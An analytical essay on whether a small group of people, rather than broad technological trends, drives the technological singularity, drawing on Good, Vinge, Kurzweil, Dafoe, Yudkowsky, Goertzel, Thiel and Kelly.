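# Whether the technological singularity is driven by a small group of people who can choose to bring it about

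## What the claim says and what would have to be true

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. People who discuss it usually have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, but they disagree about what would cause it. Some think broad technical and economic forces are leading to it, regardless of who does the work. Others think it will happen only if particular people and organisations decide to build the machines. The claim that a few people decide whether it happens combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

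### Three meanings of the word

The underlying argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, considered a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

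In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's argument and called the event "the Singularity". John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary progress speeding up. Vinge thought the essence of the event was superhuman intelligence, and that our existing models of the future would stop working past that point. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

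The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the word for a period when technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly and people merge with their machines. He describes this period in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and derives it from a "law of accelerating returns", the idea that technological evolution speeds itself up. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disputes Kurzweil's version, treats the three men as founders of three schools. The forum LessWrong lists these as intelligence explosion (Good), event horizon (Vinge) and accelerating change (Kurzweil).

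The choice of definition can prejudge what causes the singularity. Good's intelligence explosion needs a first machine, which someone has to build. Kurzweil's singularity is the steep part of a curve that sums up everybody's work, so no particular person is responsible for it. Adopting Kurzweil's definition therefore goes a good way towards assuming that no one directs the singularity. Vinge's definition suits the question better because it picks out an event and leaves the cause open.

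### Trends, projects and technological determinism

On the trend view, the singularity will come from broad technical and economic forces, whoever does the work, while on the project view it depends on identifiable people who decide to bring it about. Vinge's essay contains both views. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. But he also wrote that "we are the initiators", free to set the initial conditions, and compared the event to an avalanche, which small things can trigger.

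The Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, leaned towards the project view. Its researchers suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would not be enough to solve it. If progress depends on insight, it matters who has it. The Institute added that intervening would be pointless if the outcome were predetermined, but by "outcome" it meant whether the consequences would be good or bad. Someone can believe that this is undecided and still expect the intelligence explosion to happen regardless.

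The trend view applies technological determinism to one technology. This much older thesis holds that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), citing a 2015 treatment by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, separates a strong form from a weak one. In the strong form, technology follows its internal logic and determines social change. In the weak form, society pushes back, but technical momentum still has more influence.

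Hardly anyone calls themselves a technological determinist. Dafoe noted that scholars mostly use the label to dismiss an opponent, and he set out to rescue the claims behind it. He returned to the dispute in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, when he was working at Google DeepMind. Social constructivists take the opposing view. They are historians and sociologists who study inventions in detail, find people with rival ideas, dead ends and detours, and conclude that the bicycle, for example, could have looked different. Dafoe replies that the answer depends on the scale of the study. Scholars who look closely at daily decisions tend to find that individuals mattered, while those who compare centuries tend to find patterns that individuals barely affect. He imagines a science of waves in which one school studies wind and another studies stones thrown into the water.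 A third scientist notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, but cannot say why. The other two schools would be wrong to dismiss the Moon's influence just because the third scientist cannot explain it.

Dafoe argues that the large patterns hold because of competition. Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. Critics of determinism say that technology only opens a door and that people choose whether to walk through it. Jedlička takes this image from the historian Alex Roland, for whom people choose both when they invent a technology and when they adopt it. Dafoe accepts the image and adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

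Dafoe's main case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them to stop making guns, until the skill was lost. Japan lived that way for roughly two hundred years. Then in 1853 Commodore Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and the upheaval that followed ended with a government bent on modernising. Japan had made a real choice, but it lasted only as long as stronger powers left the country alone.

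This is a good case for the theory, and Dafoe admits that few others are so clear-cut. But it is a case of adoption, since Japan had to respond to steamships that already existed. Competition explains very well why a group cannot ignore a machine that its rival owns. It explains less well why anyone builds a machine that no rival has yet, as would be true of the first superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). Dafoe answers that people anticipate the threat and act before it arrives, but he concedes that a critic could say with equal justification that an ideology of greatness or profit motivates them.

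### Four claims in one

For a small group to be what drives the singularity, in the sense of being able to choose it, four things would have to be true:

1. Progress towards the singularity depends on decisions that could have gone otherwise.
2. The people who make those decisions are few.
3. Those people are hard to replace: if they did not act, nobody else would soon do much the same thing.
4. They can act on their choice in both directions, to hold the singularity back as well as to hasten it.

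Every technology so far has depended on human decisions, so the claim about decisions has content only if other options were available and would have led to a different outcome. Whether the claim is true also depends on the route to the singularity. Vinge listed four: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that networks and interfaces were already advancing without most of their developers recognising this as progress towards the singularity. If the singularity came that way, a great many people would have caused it without choosing to. Even on the AI route, Vinge pictured researchers protesting afterwards that they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

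How many people decide depends on what counts as deciding. A researcher may have the idea, an executive may approve the budget, and a government may allow or forbid the result. Counting only one of these gives too low a number if the others have a veto.

The claim about replacement requires a counterfactual, a judgement of what would have happened if a given person or group had not acted. It is easy to confuse replacing one member of a group with replacing the whole group. Suppose five companies are at the front of the field, each a few months behind the one ahead. If any one of them shut down, the others would make up for the loss within a year, so each is replaceable. If all five shut down, progress might be delayed by decades. In this case, "no company matters, because another would do it" and "five companies decide everything" may both be right.

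The power to hasten the singularity is also very different from the power to delay it. Only one group has to succeed to hasten it, but delaying it requires every group that could succeed to abstain or be stopped. A company might therefore be able to bring the singularity forward by years but be unable to delay it by a month. Such a company has influence, but it's a stretch to say that it can choose whether the singularity happens.

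Cutting a large claim into parts makes it easier to test, and it also shows how much confidence the whole deserves. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, did this for Vinge's forecast. Let A be the arrival of human-level AI within a hundred years, B the rapid self-improvement of that AI, and C the transformation of the world that follows. Since C requires B and B requires A,

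p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A),

where p(B|A) means the probability of B given A. Nielsen allowed a reasonable person anything from 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two steps and from 0.2 to 0.9 for the last, which puts the whole somewhere between 0.2 percent and a little over 70 percent. His narrower, "moderate" ranges gave roughly 1 to 50 percent.

The same rule applies to the four claims above. Someone who gives the first an 80 percent chance, and each later one 80 percent assuming the earlier ones hold, must give all four together about a 41 percent chance. A commenter on Nielsen's essay reasonably worried that one can make any claim look less likely by splitting it into more steps and giving each a middling probability. Nielsen replied that an extra step changes nothing if the conditional probabilities are right. So one should not treat the four claims as independent, because if the deciders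 are very few and very hard to replace, it is more likely that they could also hold back.

Whether anyone *should* bring the singularity about is a separate question. Good began his paper by stating that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". If he was right, that is a reason to build the machine, but it is not evidence about how many people could build it or whether others would if those people declined. Someone can also believe that a handful of executives control the whole process and want them stopped. The four claims do bear on the moral question, because there is less point in telling people to refrain if refraining would change nothing.

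### Whether, when and in what form

Saying that a group "decides" could mean that it decides whether a technology ever arrives, when it arrives, or in what form. The form includes who controls the technology, what its makers design it to do and what precautions they take.

Suppose a company brings about the singularity in 2030, and without that company a rival would have done so in 2036. Then the company made the singularity happen six years earlier, but did not determine whether it happened. It may also have determined the form the singularity took, if its machine differs in some lasting way from the one the rival would have built. If the rival would also have finished in 2030, the company had no effect on the date. If nobody else would ever have finished, the company determined whether the singularity happened.

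The six-year figure depends on what is removed and when. If the founders had never met, their staff and investors would have gone elsewhere and made up some of the lost time. If the company shut down in 2029, after its methods had leaked, the rival might need only a year. A delay can also change more than the date. A treaty, a war or a discovery about how to control such machines might come in 2033, and then whoever moved the date would also have changed what form the singularity takes, or even whether it happens.

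Dafoe argues that such gaps are usually modest in AI. The idea of training neural networks by gradient descent, which means adjusting a network's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors, existed long before it had much effect, because it needed cheap compute (the computing power that AI models use). Once compute is cheap, any doctoral student can run the experiment, so the breakthrough is unlikely to come much later. Individuals can therefore move the date only within a limited period. The argument is strong for ideas that a student can test, but weaker for systems that take the resources of a very large company to train, because far fewer people could replace the builder.

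Many public statements about AI take its arrival for granted and leave open only when and how it will come. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI (2026)*, a study of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, finds this in the testimony of Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI. Altman never said outright that AI was inevitable, but he treated when and how to release it as the only choices left, although he had more say over its existence than almost anyone else in the room. Senator Richard Blumenthal told those who wanted a pause that he did not think one would happen. *The Compulsory Imaginary (2026)* points to similar language in a 2024 essay by Altman about "the path to the Intelligence Age", since the phrase implies that the path exists before anyone chooses to take it. That reading is a little harsh, because Altman says in the same sentence that the path is paved with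 "compute, energy, and human will".

### Why agreement on the dates does not settle who drives

Two people can accept every detail of the 2030 and 2036 example and still disagree about who drives the singularity, partly because they are considering different timescales. A historian looking at a whole century will treat six years as negligible and credit the long-run trend. To a government in office in 2030, or to someone who dies in 2033, the six years matter more than the trend. Dafoe holds both views. He defends determinism about the long run, and he joined DeepMind partly because he believes that the character and ideas of a few individuals matter a great deal at pivotal moments.

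Saying that a small group "drives" the singularity also suggests that the group is responsible for it. A person who does something that others would have done anyway has still done it, and the constructivists worry that talk of inevitability excuses such people. Dafoe worries instead that reformers with a naive picture of what they can change will put their effort where it meets equal resistance from the system. Because the constructivists are asking who is responsible and Dafoe is asking where effort would be effective, the same six years can matter to their question and hardly at all to his.

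Some people see both impersonal trends and individuals as driving technology. *The Stories We Govern By (2025)* finds that the investor Marc Andreessen celebrates entrepreneurs and rejects technological determinism in theory, yet treats markets and innovation as the only way to prosperity. For Andreessen, the trend operates through entrepreneurs, so it makes little sense to him to ask which of the two is in control. The same study describes DAIR, a research institute critical of the big AI companies, as calling for collective resistance to a course that the institute presents in nearly fatalistic terms.

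Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, and less about the machines themselves. The dispute over who drives the singularity seems similar, but one part of it does depend on the machines. If a careless builder would produce a catastrophe and a careful one would not, then whoever builds the machine first decides nearly everything, even if the date moves by only a month. If all the likely builders would produce much the same machine, then the company in the example changed only the date, by six years.

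## The singularity as a project to carry out

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of the founding texts of the project view between 1999 and 2001, when he was about twenty. He belonged to a circle of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He wanted its members to work on the singularity as well as talk about it.

### A name for people who act

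According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, the word "Singularitarian" was coined by Mark Plus, one of the Extropians, a transhumanist movement with strong individualist tendencies. An early definition covered anyone who argued that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, reserved the word for people who try to make the singularity happen. He called "act" the key word, so thinking the singularity possible or probable was no longer enough. He rated someone who helps when a chance happens to arise as 25 percent Singularitarian, someone who looks for chances as 50 percent, and someone who makes full plans and creates the chances as 80 percent.

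Yudkowsky didn't require Singularitarians to think that the singularity needed them. A Singularitarian had to be willing to carry on alone if all the others died in a trucking accident, but also had to count anyone else's success as their own. He believed that someone would eventually succeed. If humanity lasts long enough, he argued, someone will create either a superintelligence or a weapon that can destroy everyone, and people can choose only which comes first. He wanted the superintelligence first, and soon, because about 150,000 people were dying every day and he hoped that his four grandparents, all still alive, would live to see the singularity.

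Yudkowsky ruled out getting the order right by slowing the weapons down. He thought a ban in the Western democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists, and that politicians who learned to fear one technology would then regulate others, including AI. He also knew people who thought AI was the deadly technology and nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom, was the hopeful one. If each camp sabotaged the other, both would lose. So he thought a few determined people could speed up a technology they wanted, but nobody could safely hold back one they feared.

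His definition didn't last. In a chapter of his 2005 book, reproduced by the Kurzweil Library, Ray Kurzweil defines a singularitarian as anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. Others apply the word to anyone who predicts a singularity. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

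### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set out what the activists should do. He called the document an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future rather than predict it. The goal was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself and so set off the kind of intelligence explosion Good had described. He set 2010 as the target date and preferred 2005.

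Yudkowsky planned backwards from the seed AI, asking what would have to exist before it. The first steps were modest. They included Flare, a new programming language that would be easy to extend, and Aicore, a free and open framework for AI programs. Outside programmers could add modules to Aicore for particular subjects, such as chess or cash-flow analysis. Its early versions would mostly help people write and debug software. He chose this use because it would bring in money and because a program that understands programs is a step towards one that can improve itself. By his figures, information technology took half of all capital spending in the United States, so companies would have good reason to adopt anything that made software cheaper. An industry would grow up around Aicore, and its volunteers and firms would improve the system much faster than his own group could. The later steps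 were a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for the machine) that could optimise itself and, finally, the seed AI, running on rented supercomputers.

He wanted an industry because he thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. His model was the World Wide Web, where small teams had designed the core technologies and the rest of the world had supplied the content. So even this plan resembles Vinge's avalanche more than a secret laboratory. The small group starts the work, but thousands of other people do most of it for their own reasons, such as profit or curiosity, and the group's main task is to keep them moving in the right direction.

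The group would need an organisation, the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky described how it might grow with its funding. The legal work to set it up would cost between $1,000 and $12,000. With between $100,000 and $1 million, it could employ at least two full-time developers, one working on Flare and Yudkowsky himself on Aicore. With about $10 million, it could have whole development teams and paid writers. With $100 million to $1 billion, it "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity", perhaps even in time. He admitted that these figures were guesses, even as to the order of magnitude. Elsewhere in the plan, he imagined an institute of a couple of dozen people, which he thought could probably reach the Singularity given unlimited time.

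Yudkowsky planned to start with foundation grants and raise most of the money from rich people in Silicon Valley. He rejected venture capital because investors would probably insist on keeping the design private, which would mean having ten paid developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers. He also doubted that they would fund a company whose real purpose was to end the human condition. He expected to win about one useful recruit for every thousand people who read an article on the subject.

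The plan also provided for people who might want to stop it. If governments passed hostile laws, the project would move to Australia or China, and if necessary its programmers would go underground and contribute anonymously. Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" was that, with the seed AI almost ready to run, the institute's own board would be made up of donors who liked the idea but never really believed in it, and who would lose their nerve or start to meddle with the design. His remedy was to publish nearly everything, so that the engineers could take the code and leave. When he discussed who should decide how to program the final AI, he first answered "Well, me, of course", and then, more seriously, whoever knew the most about it. He didn't want the decision left to the board or to a vote, whether among Singularitarians or among everyone on the planet.

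Few documents give so much power to such a small group. The founders of such a project could choose to start it, but they would have given up most of their ability to stop it. Yudkowsky intended that nobody could impose a delay, since any engineer who disagreed with one could leave with the code.

### Why the hurry

Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if the group made no special effort and the other technologies on the list didn't speed it up. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and copying human minds into computers at 2040. He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that could kill everyone, so he thought AI had to arrive at least ten years ahead of his estimate. He thought this was possible because AI needed relatively little equipment and money was easy to put to use there. He considered copying minds too far behind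 to arrive before nanotechnology.

The project depends much more on trends than Yudkowsky's language suggests, because he took both the deadline and the size of the gap from forecasts of what the world would do without him. His principles included what he called "Clemmensen's Law", according to which the existing system is good enough to reach the singularity, small changes to it will hardly affect the date, and large ones will probably cause delay. He concluded that activists should keep out of politics and social reform. But if small changes hardly matter, he needs to explain why an institute with two programmers would matter so much. He would presumably answer that the law is about social systems and that the institute would work on the technology directly.

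Taken literally, the plan was meant only to change when the singularity happened, by ten to fifteen years. But if nanotechnology came first and destroyed the world, no one would ever build an AI, so the timing could determine whether the singularity happened at all. The case for haste therefore depended at least as much on the forecast about weapons as on any forecast about AI. In case nanotechnology did come first, Yudkowsky proposed survival stations in space and an AI design that would make up for crude thinking with the enormous speed of computers built by nanotechnology.

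In a note added after the institute opened in July 2000, he declared much of the plan obsolete. The institute no longer intended to work in the open and might not need the AI industry. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, so the plan now relied on even fewer people. Improvements in his theory had persuaded him that the job might take fewer resources than he had thought.

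### The quarrel with Kurzweil

In June 2002 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the same mailing list as Yudkowsky, wrote that Kurzweil was helping people understand the singularity and probably hoped to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, replied that Kurzweil did not want to influence the singularity at all and could not even make sense of the suggestion. He argued that Kurzweil wins his argument when the audience agrees that the singularity will happen. If somebody then says that certain research would bring it sooner, Kurzweil would hear an admission that it might not happen without that research, so he has to reject the claim. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil was "a man with an idea" when the movement needed people with a cause. As a test, he proposed that Kurzweil use his next book to urge students to enter the relevant professions,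 or give some money to research on modelling the brain.

The inference that Yudkowsky attributes to Kurzweil is invalid, because an event can be certain and still come sooner if people work at it. Yudkowsky recognized this. He thought one could say both that copying the brain proves that AI is possible and that a real theory of intelligence might deliver it earlier, and he complained that this was too complicated for Kurzweil to say on television. The trend view is therefore logically compatible with trying to bring the singularity about sooner, whether or not Kurzweil himself ruled that out.

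Kurzweil had given some support for the charge a few days earlier, in *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), an online event Yudkowsky attended. When a programmer asked which projects he could join, Kurzweil told him that the singularity would emerge from thousands of smaller advances in many fields and that "There's no single Singularity study." Yudkowsky asked what the two guests would say to the first team to build a self-improving AI if that team were in the chatroom. Kurzweil doubted there would be such a clear threshold, since narrow programs already improved themselves, and then offered "Respect your elders". Vinge answered more seriously that he had no sure advice on safety but thought arms races against the clock were the most likely to end in disaster, which was awkward for Yudkowsky because his own plan was a race against the clock.

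Much of the disagreement comes from the first-team question. Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology, and Kurzweil replied that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky found the reply bizarre. It makes more sense given Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, because AIs that do research are then the next tools to speed up progress, and the curve already includes them. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks everything that matters follows from the first superhuman machine.

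Kurzweil's own writing suggests that he did want to influence events. More and Kurzweil (2002) discussed the problem in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, four months before the quarrel. Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, expected a singularity but denied that it was inevitable. He thought it would take hard work and some luck, and he worried about "Passive Singularitarians" who treat it as a salvation that other people will provide. He had already seen similar passivity in people who hoped to live for centuries but didn't exercise. Kurzweil also disliked this attitude, because the technology could go badly wrong and people needed to pay attention to the ethics. But he did not accept that a cultural revolt could stop progress. Two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly disturbed the trends he tracked, and he compared legal and ethical obstacles to stones in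 a river, which the water flows around.

Kurzweil kept to this position in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he argues that giving up dangerous technologies would only drive them underground. He calls instead for more work on defences, including a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project against engineered viruses. So he thought people had a good deal of influence over the form of the singularity but very little over whether it happens. Yudkowsky's claim that Kurzweil's outlook left no room for influence "in any way" was too strong. His narrower complaint, that Kurzweil gave nobody a reason to hurry the singularity along, looks fair.

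In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), Kurzweil recalled his family's belief that every problem has a solution, and that he could find it and should then put it into practice. He had spent his career inventing things on that principle. He reconciled this belief in individual effort with his forecasts by comparing technological progress to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well. Similarly, he thought the overall progress of information technology was predictable, even though nobody could say which company or project would succeed.

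The comparison holds as long as there are many molecules and none is very large. A gas of five molecules would have no reliable temperature. If only a few groups can do the decisive work, what happens to each of them affects the whole, and the averages that make Kurzweil's curves smooth are no longer reliable.

### Goertzel's ten years

Goertzel, whose remark had started the quarrel, set out his own plan in a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". He also made the case under the title "Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really, Really Try". He thought the date depended on effort, and that people who ask when AGI will come overlook this. He compared them to an athlete who asks how likely the team is to win, as if that didn't depend on how hard the team plays. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, he told the audience that he had seven years left. A reporter for The New Atlantis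 (2009), a journal sceptical of such projects, recalled the condition about really trying and noted that Goertzel ended by asking for money and C++ programmers.

He soon put a price on trying. In 2010 he and his colleagues were finishing a 900-page description of CogPrime, a design for human-level AI that he had been refining since about 1996. He wanted to build an "AGI toddler", a robot or a character in a virtual world that could respond sensibly to a request such as to build something surprising out of blocks. From there he expected to go on to more capable minds. He thought he needed thirty-three people:

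- ten AI programmers and five programmers for the underlying software
- five people for robotics and five for the virtual world
- a system administrator, two testers, a project manager and someone to look after the documentation
- Goertzel, his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin and a business manager.

At $130,000 each, the salaries came to about $4.3 million a year. He rounded this up to $5 million to cover computers and an office, or $25 million over five years. In a cheaper country it might cost $10 million to $13 million. He thought the toddler would most likely be ready within the five years, but said it might take seven or eight.

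At that point he had prospective funding for only a handful of people for two years. Rich people listened to him politely, he reported, but when they asked an AI expert at the local university, they were likely to hear that human-level AI was centuries away. If they read Kurzweil, they found a date of 2029, which gave an investor no reason to think about it before 2025 or so. He had identified a weakness in forecasts that leave out what people do, because someone who believes the date may decide to wait for it. He hoped for a demonstration striking enough to do for AGI what Sputnik had done for space flight, but he needed funding to build one.

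Goertzel's budget is useful because it makes "really trying" something one could check. Without it, the forecast could never be proved wrong, since people could always say afterwards that nobody had tried hard enough. It's still hard to know what to make of his earlier experience. Between 1998 and 2001, his company Webmind had employed a research team of forty-five on AGI, more than the thirty-three people he asked for in 2010. A sceptical investor could reasonably have asked why a smaller team would succeed where Webmind's had not, though Goertzel said the earlier work had taught him a lot, including what not to do.

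### Thiel against waiting

At the same 2009 conference, the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel gave a different reason for hurrying the singularity. He suggested that the most dangerous possibility might be that it would take too long. He had read out a list of things that might go wrong and asked the audience to raise their hands for the ones that worried them. The New Atlantis reported that about a tenth worried about robots that kill people, while nearly a third, to laughter and applause, chose the singularity taking too long.

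He reasoned that all credit is a claim on the future. Lenders can expect to be repaid if the economy keeps growing, but when growth falls short, borrowers can't pay what they owe and a crisis follows. He therefore regarded the crash of 2008 as a failure of technology more than of housing or banking. He said American wages had stagnated since 1973, although people in the 1960s had expected to become rich and idle. In his view, society had already borrowed against rapid progress and now had to achieve it.

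The reporter compared this to a poker player who claims the pot with a weak hand because he has already promised the winnings to his landlord. When the reporter asked what would happen once growth reached its limits, Thiel replied that people would have to deal with that when it came. A reader of the report also disputed Thiel's facts, saying that pay had risen considerably if one counts benefits such as health insurance, and that average working hours had fallen from 1,888 a year in 1973 to 1,792. Even if Thiel was right about both debt and wages, his argument would show only that the economy needs steady growth, not that it needs a superintelligence. People could also respond to the danger by borrowing less.

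Thiel's objection to waiting doesn't depend on any of this. In *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, a 2015 Conversations with Tyler interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him which single number would tell a man waking from a long nap that the era of slow progress was over. Thiel rejected the premise because he doesn't think stagnation will end, or fail to end, automatically. He made the same complaint about the accelerating charts in Kurzweil's book, which he thinks encourage people to "sit back, eat popcorn, and watch the movie of the future unfold." He added that progress will never resume if everyone takes a nap.

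Thiel also offered an explanation of how individual choices add up. Starting a software company might cost $100,000, while getting a new drug past the American regulator might cost a billion, so talented people went into software. Their successes attracted more people, and failures in other fields put people off. He thought a few conspicuous successes in a neglected field could reverse this. Individuals matter in this explanation because somebody has to produce the first success. The nap argument, however, is about what happens if *everyone* stops. It supports the claim that progress depends on human decisions, but those decisions could be spread over millions of people.

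Thiel was still arguing on the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times* (*A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel*, 2025) that a lack of progress could end in catastrophe.

### What became of the plans

The Singularity Institute did not build a seed AI by 2005 or by 2010, and Goertzel's ten years ended in 2016 without a human-level machine. Thiel, the kind of backer Yudkowsky had hoped for, was one of the institute's early funders, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yudkowsky came to oppose building superintelligence altogether. The war he had wanted to prevent did not happen. The nanotechnology he feared did not arrive around 2010, so the deadline that had justified the haste was wrong.

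Yudkowsky stated that 2005 and 2010 were targets, not the most likely dates, so it would be unfair to treat them as failed predictions. But he and Goertzel predicted that a small team with the right design could do the job, and they were wrong about what the job would require. Yudkowsky and his institute had counted on original design and did not believe a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. The most capable AI systems of 2026 come from large companies that use fairly simple training methods with huge amounts of compute and data, which is much closer to the approach he dismissed. Goertzel's budget, by contrast, left about $700,000 a year for all the computers and the office.

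So the failures are good evidence that wanting the singularity, having a detailed plan and finding a rich supporter are not enough to bring it about. They are weaker evidence about small groups in general, because neither man got the resources he had said he needed for full speed in time to meet his date. A group of the same size with far more compute, or a better idea of how to use it, might have done much better. We also can't learn much about replaceability from a failed project, because it produced no achievement that someone else might have duplicated. And people who could not hasten the singularity in 2005 could not test whether those who can hasten it could also hold it back.

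A project that misses its goal can still affect events through the people it brings together. Thiel, for example, also invested in the AI company DeepMind. The missed dates do not yet support Kurzweil's curves, because the dates he predicted, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, are still in the future.

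## The singularity as a trend that nobody directs

Kurzweil's dates rest on a theory of why technology speeds up. If the theory is right, the singularity needs no activists, because the ordinary work of millions of people is already leading to it. The strongest version of this view allows that people make choices, but holds that those with the same knowledge and incentives tend to choose alike, so it makes little difference who they are.

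### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) notes in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people use each generation of tools to make the next. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, so a faster computer shortens the work on its successor. People also spend more on computing as it becomes better value, which speeds up progress further. Each method of building computers eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects a new method to take over each time and the growth to continue.

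Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine, he plotted the instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five successive methods: mechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these, so although Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, he did not think that would matter much. The chart's scale turns steady exponential growth into a straight line, but the points still curved upwards. The performance that $1,000 bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

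An appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts the two loops into equations. Let V be the computing power that a given sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Better knowledge gives better computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows in proportion to how much of it there already is, which is exponential growth. To explain why his curve bends upwards, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that these grow exponentially too:

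dW/dt = c₂NV

Now the growth rate of knowledge itself grows exponentially.

Inventors don't appear in these equations, but the people who pay do, through N. The model assumes that their spending will keep growing, without explaining why. If N falls to zero, knowledge stops growing, however fast the existing computers are.

The equations also show when a slump would cause no lasting delay. The appendix treats recessions, including the Great Depression, as a weak cycle on top of exponential growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been. Suppose a slump sets computing back by a year. If spending then returns to its old path, researchers with twice the resources can make up the lost year in six months, and researchers with four times the resources can do it in three, so the delay shrinks towards zero. But if spending only resumes its growth from the lower level, the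 delay is permanent. Computing therefore returns to its earlier trend only if people decide to bring investment back to its old path.

Wars are a poor test of whether the curve depends on human decisions, because war disrupts research but also gives states a reason to buy faster computers. Governments paid for several of the machines Kurzweil cites, including those used for the 1890 American census, wartime codebreaking and the first space launches.

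The chart also makes delays hard to see. The curve that the appendix fits to the data rises by more than fourteen powers of ten between 1900 and 2000. If performance doubles every two years, a six-year delay leaves computers with an eighth of the performance they would otherwise have had. That difference is less than one power of ten, or about a sixteenth of the chart's height. The six-year gap between the company and its rival in the earlier example would look like ordinary variation.

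Choosing famous machines may also make the trend look stronger than it was, since a computer that gave poor value was less likely to become famous. The LessWrong post *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* argues more broadly that Kurzweil picks favourable examples and that plenty of technologies have not followed his law. A commenter fairly objected that this complaint is much less useful without specifics.

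### Kelly's substitutes for a time machine

A steady curve can't show that computing would have followed the same course whatever people did, because computing has only one history. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and former editor of *Wired*, admits in *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009) that proving technology follows a set path would require rerunning history to see whether the same inventions came back in roughly the same order. He offers three kinds of evidence instead: measured rates of progress hold steady when people try to change them, people on isolated continents invented things in a similar order, and most inventions have had more than one independent inventor.

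Technological development on separate continents is the closest thing to a rerun of history. The archaeologist John Troeng listed 53 prehistoric innovations that had appeared independently in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia. People in the Americas also developed 22 of them. When Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared, he found a correlation of 0.93 for the first three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of this similarity is unsurprising, since people had to master blades before they could make axes. But pottery always came before metalworking, and rock art before sewing, for no obvious practical reason.

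This is evidence of a common order. It is weaker evidence that any given invention will appear, because Troeng's list leaves out whatever only one region invented, and 31 of its 53 inventions are missing from the American record. Kelly also notes that the Americas had wheeled toys but no wheeled carts, potter's wheels or rotating millstones, and uses this to argue that the Old World had not passed its inventions on. It also shows that a civilisation can go without useful wheels for thousands of years.

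Kelly also thinks that the more specific an invention is, the less inevitable it becomes. He thinks the electric light was bound to come, but not Edison's filament of carbonised bamboo. Danny Hillis, an inventor he interviewed, describes invention as a funnel. Tens of thousands of people may have the same idea at once, but fewer than one in ten see how to do it. One in ten of those work out the details, one in ten of those get a design to work for long, and usually only one person gets the invention adopted. The details can matter more than the idea. In the Second World War, six teams independently found a formula essential to making a nuclear bomb, but only two used it in their experiments, and one of those two built the bomb.

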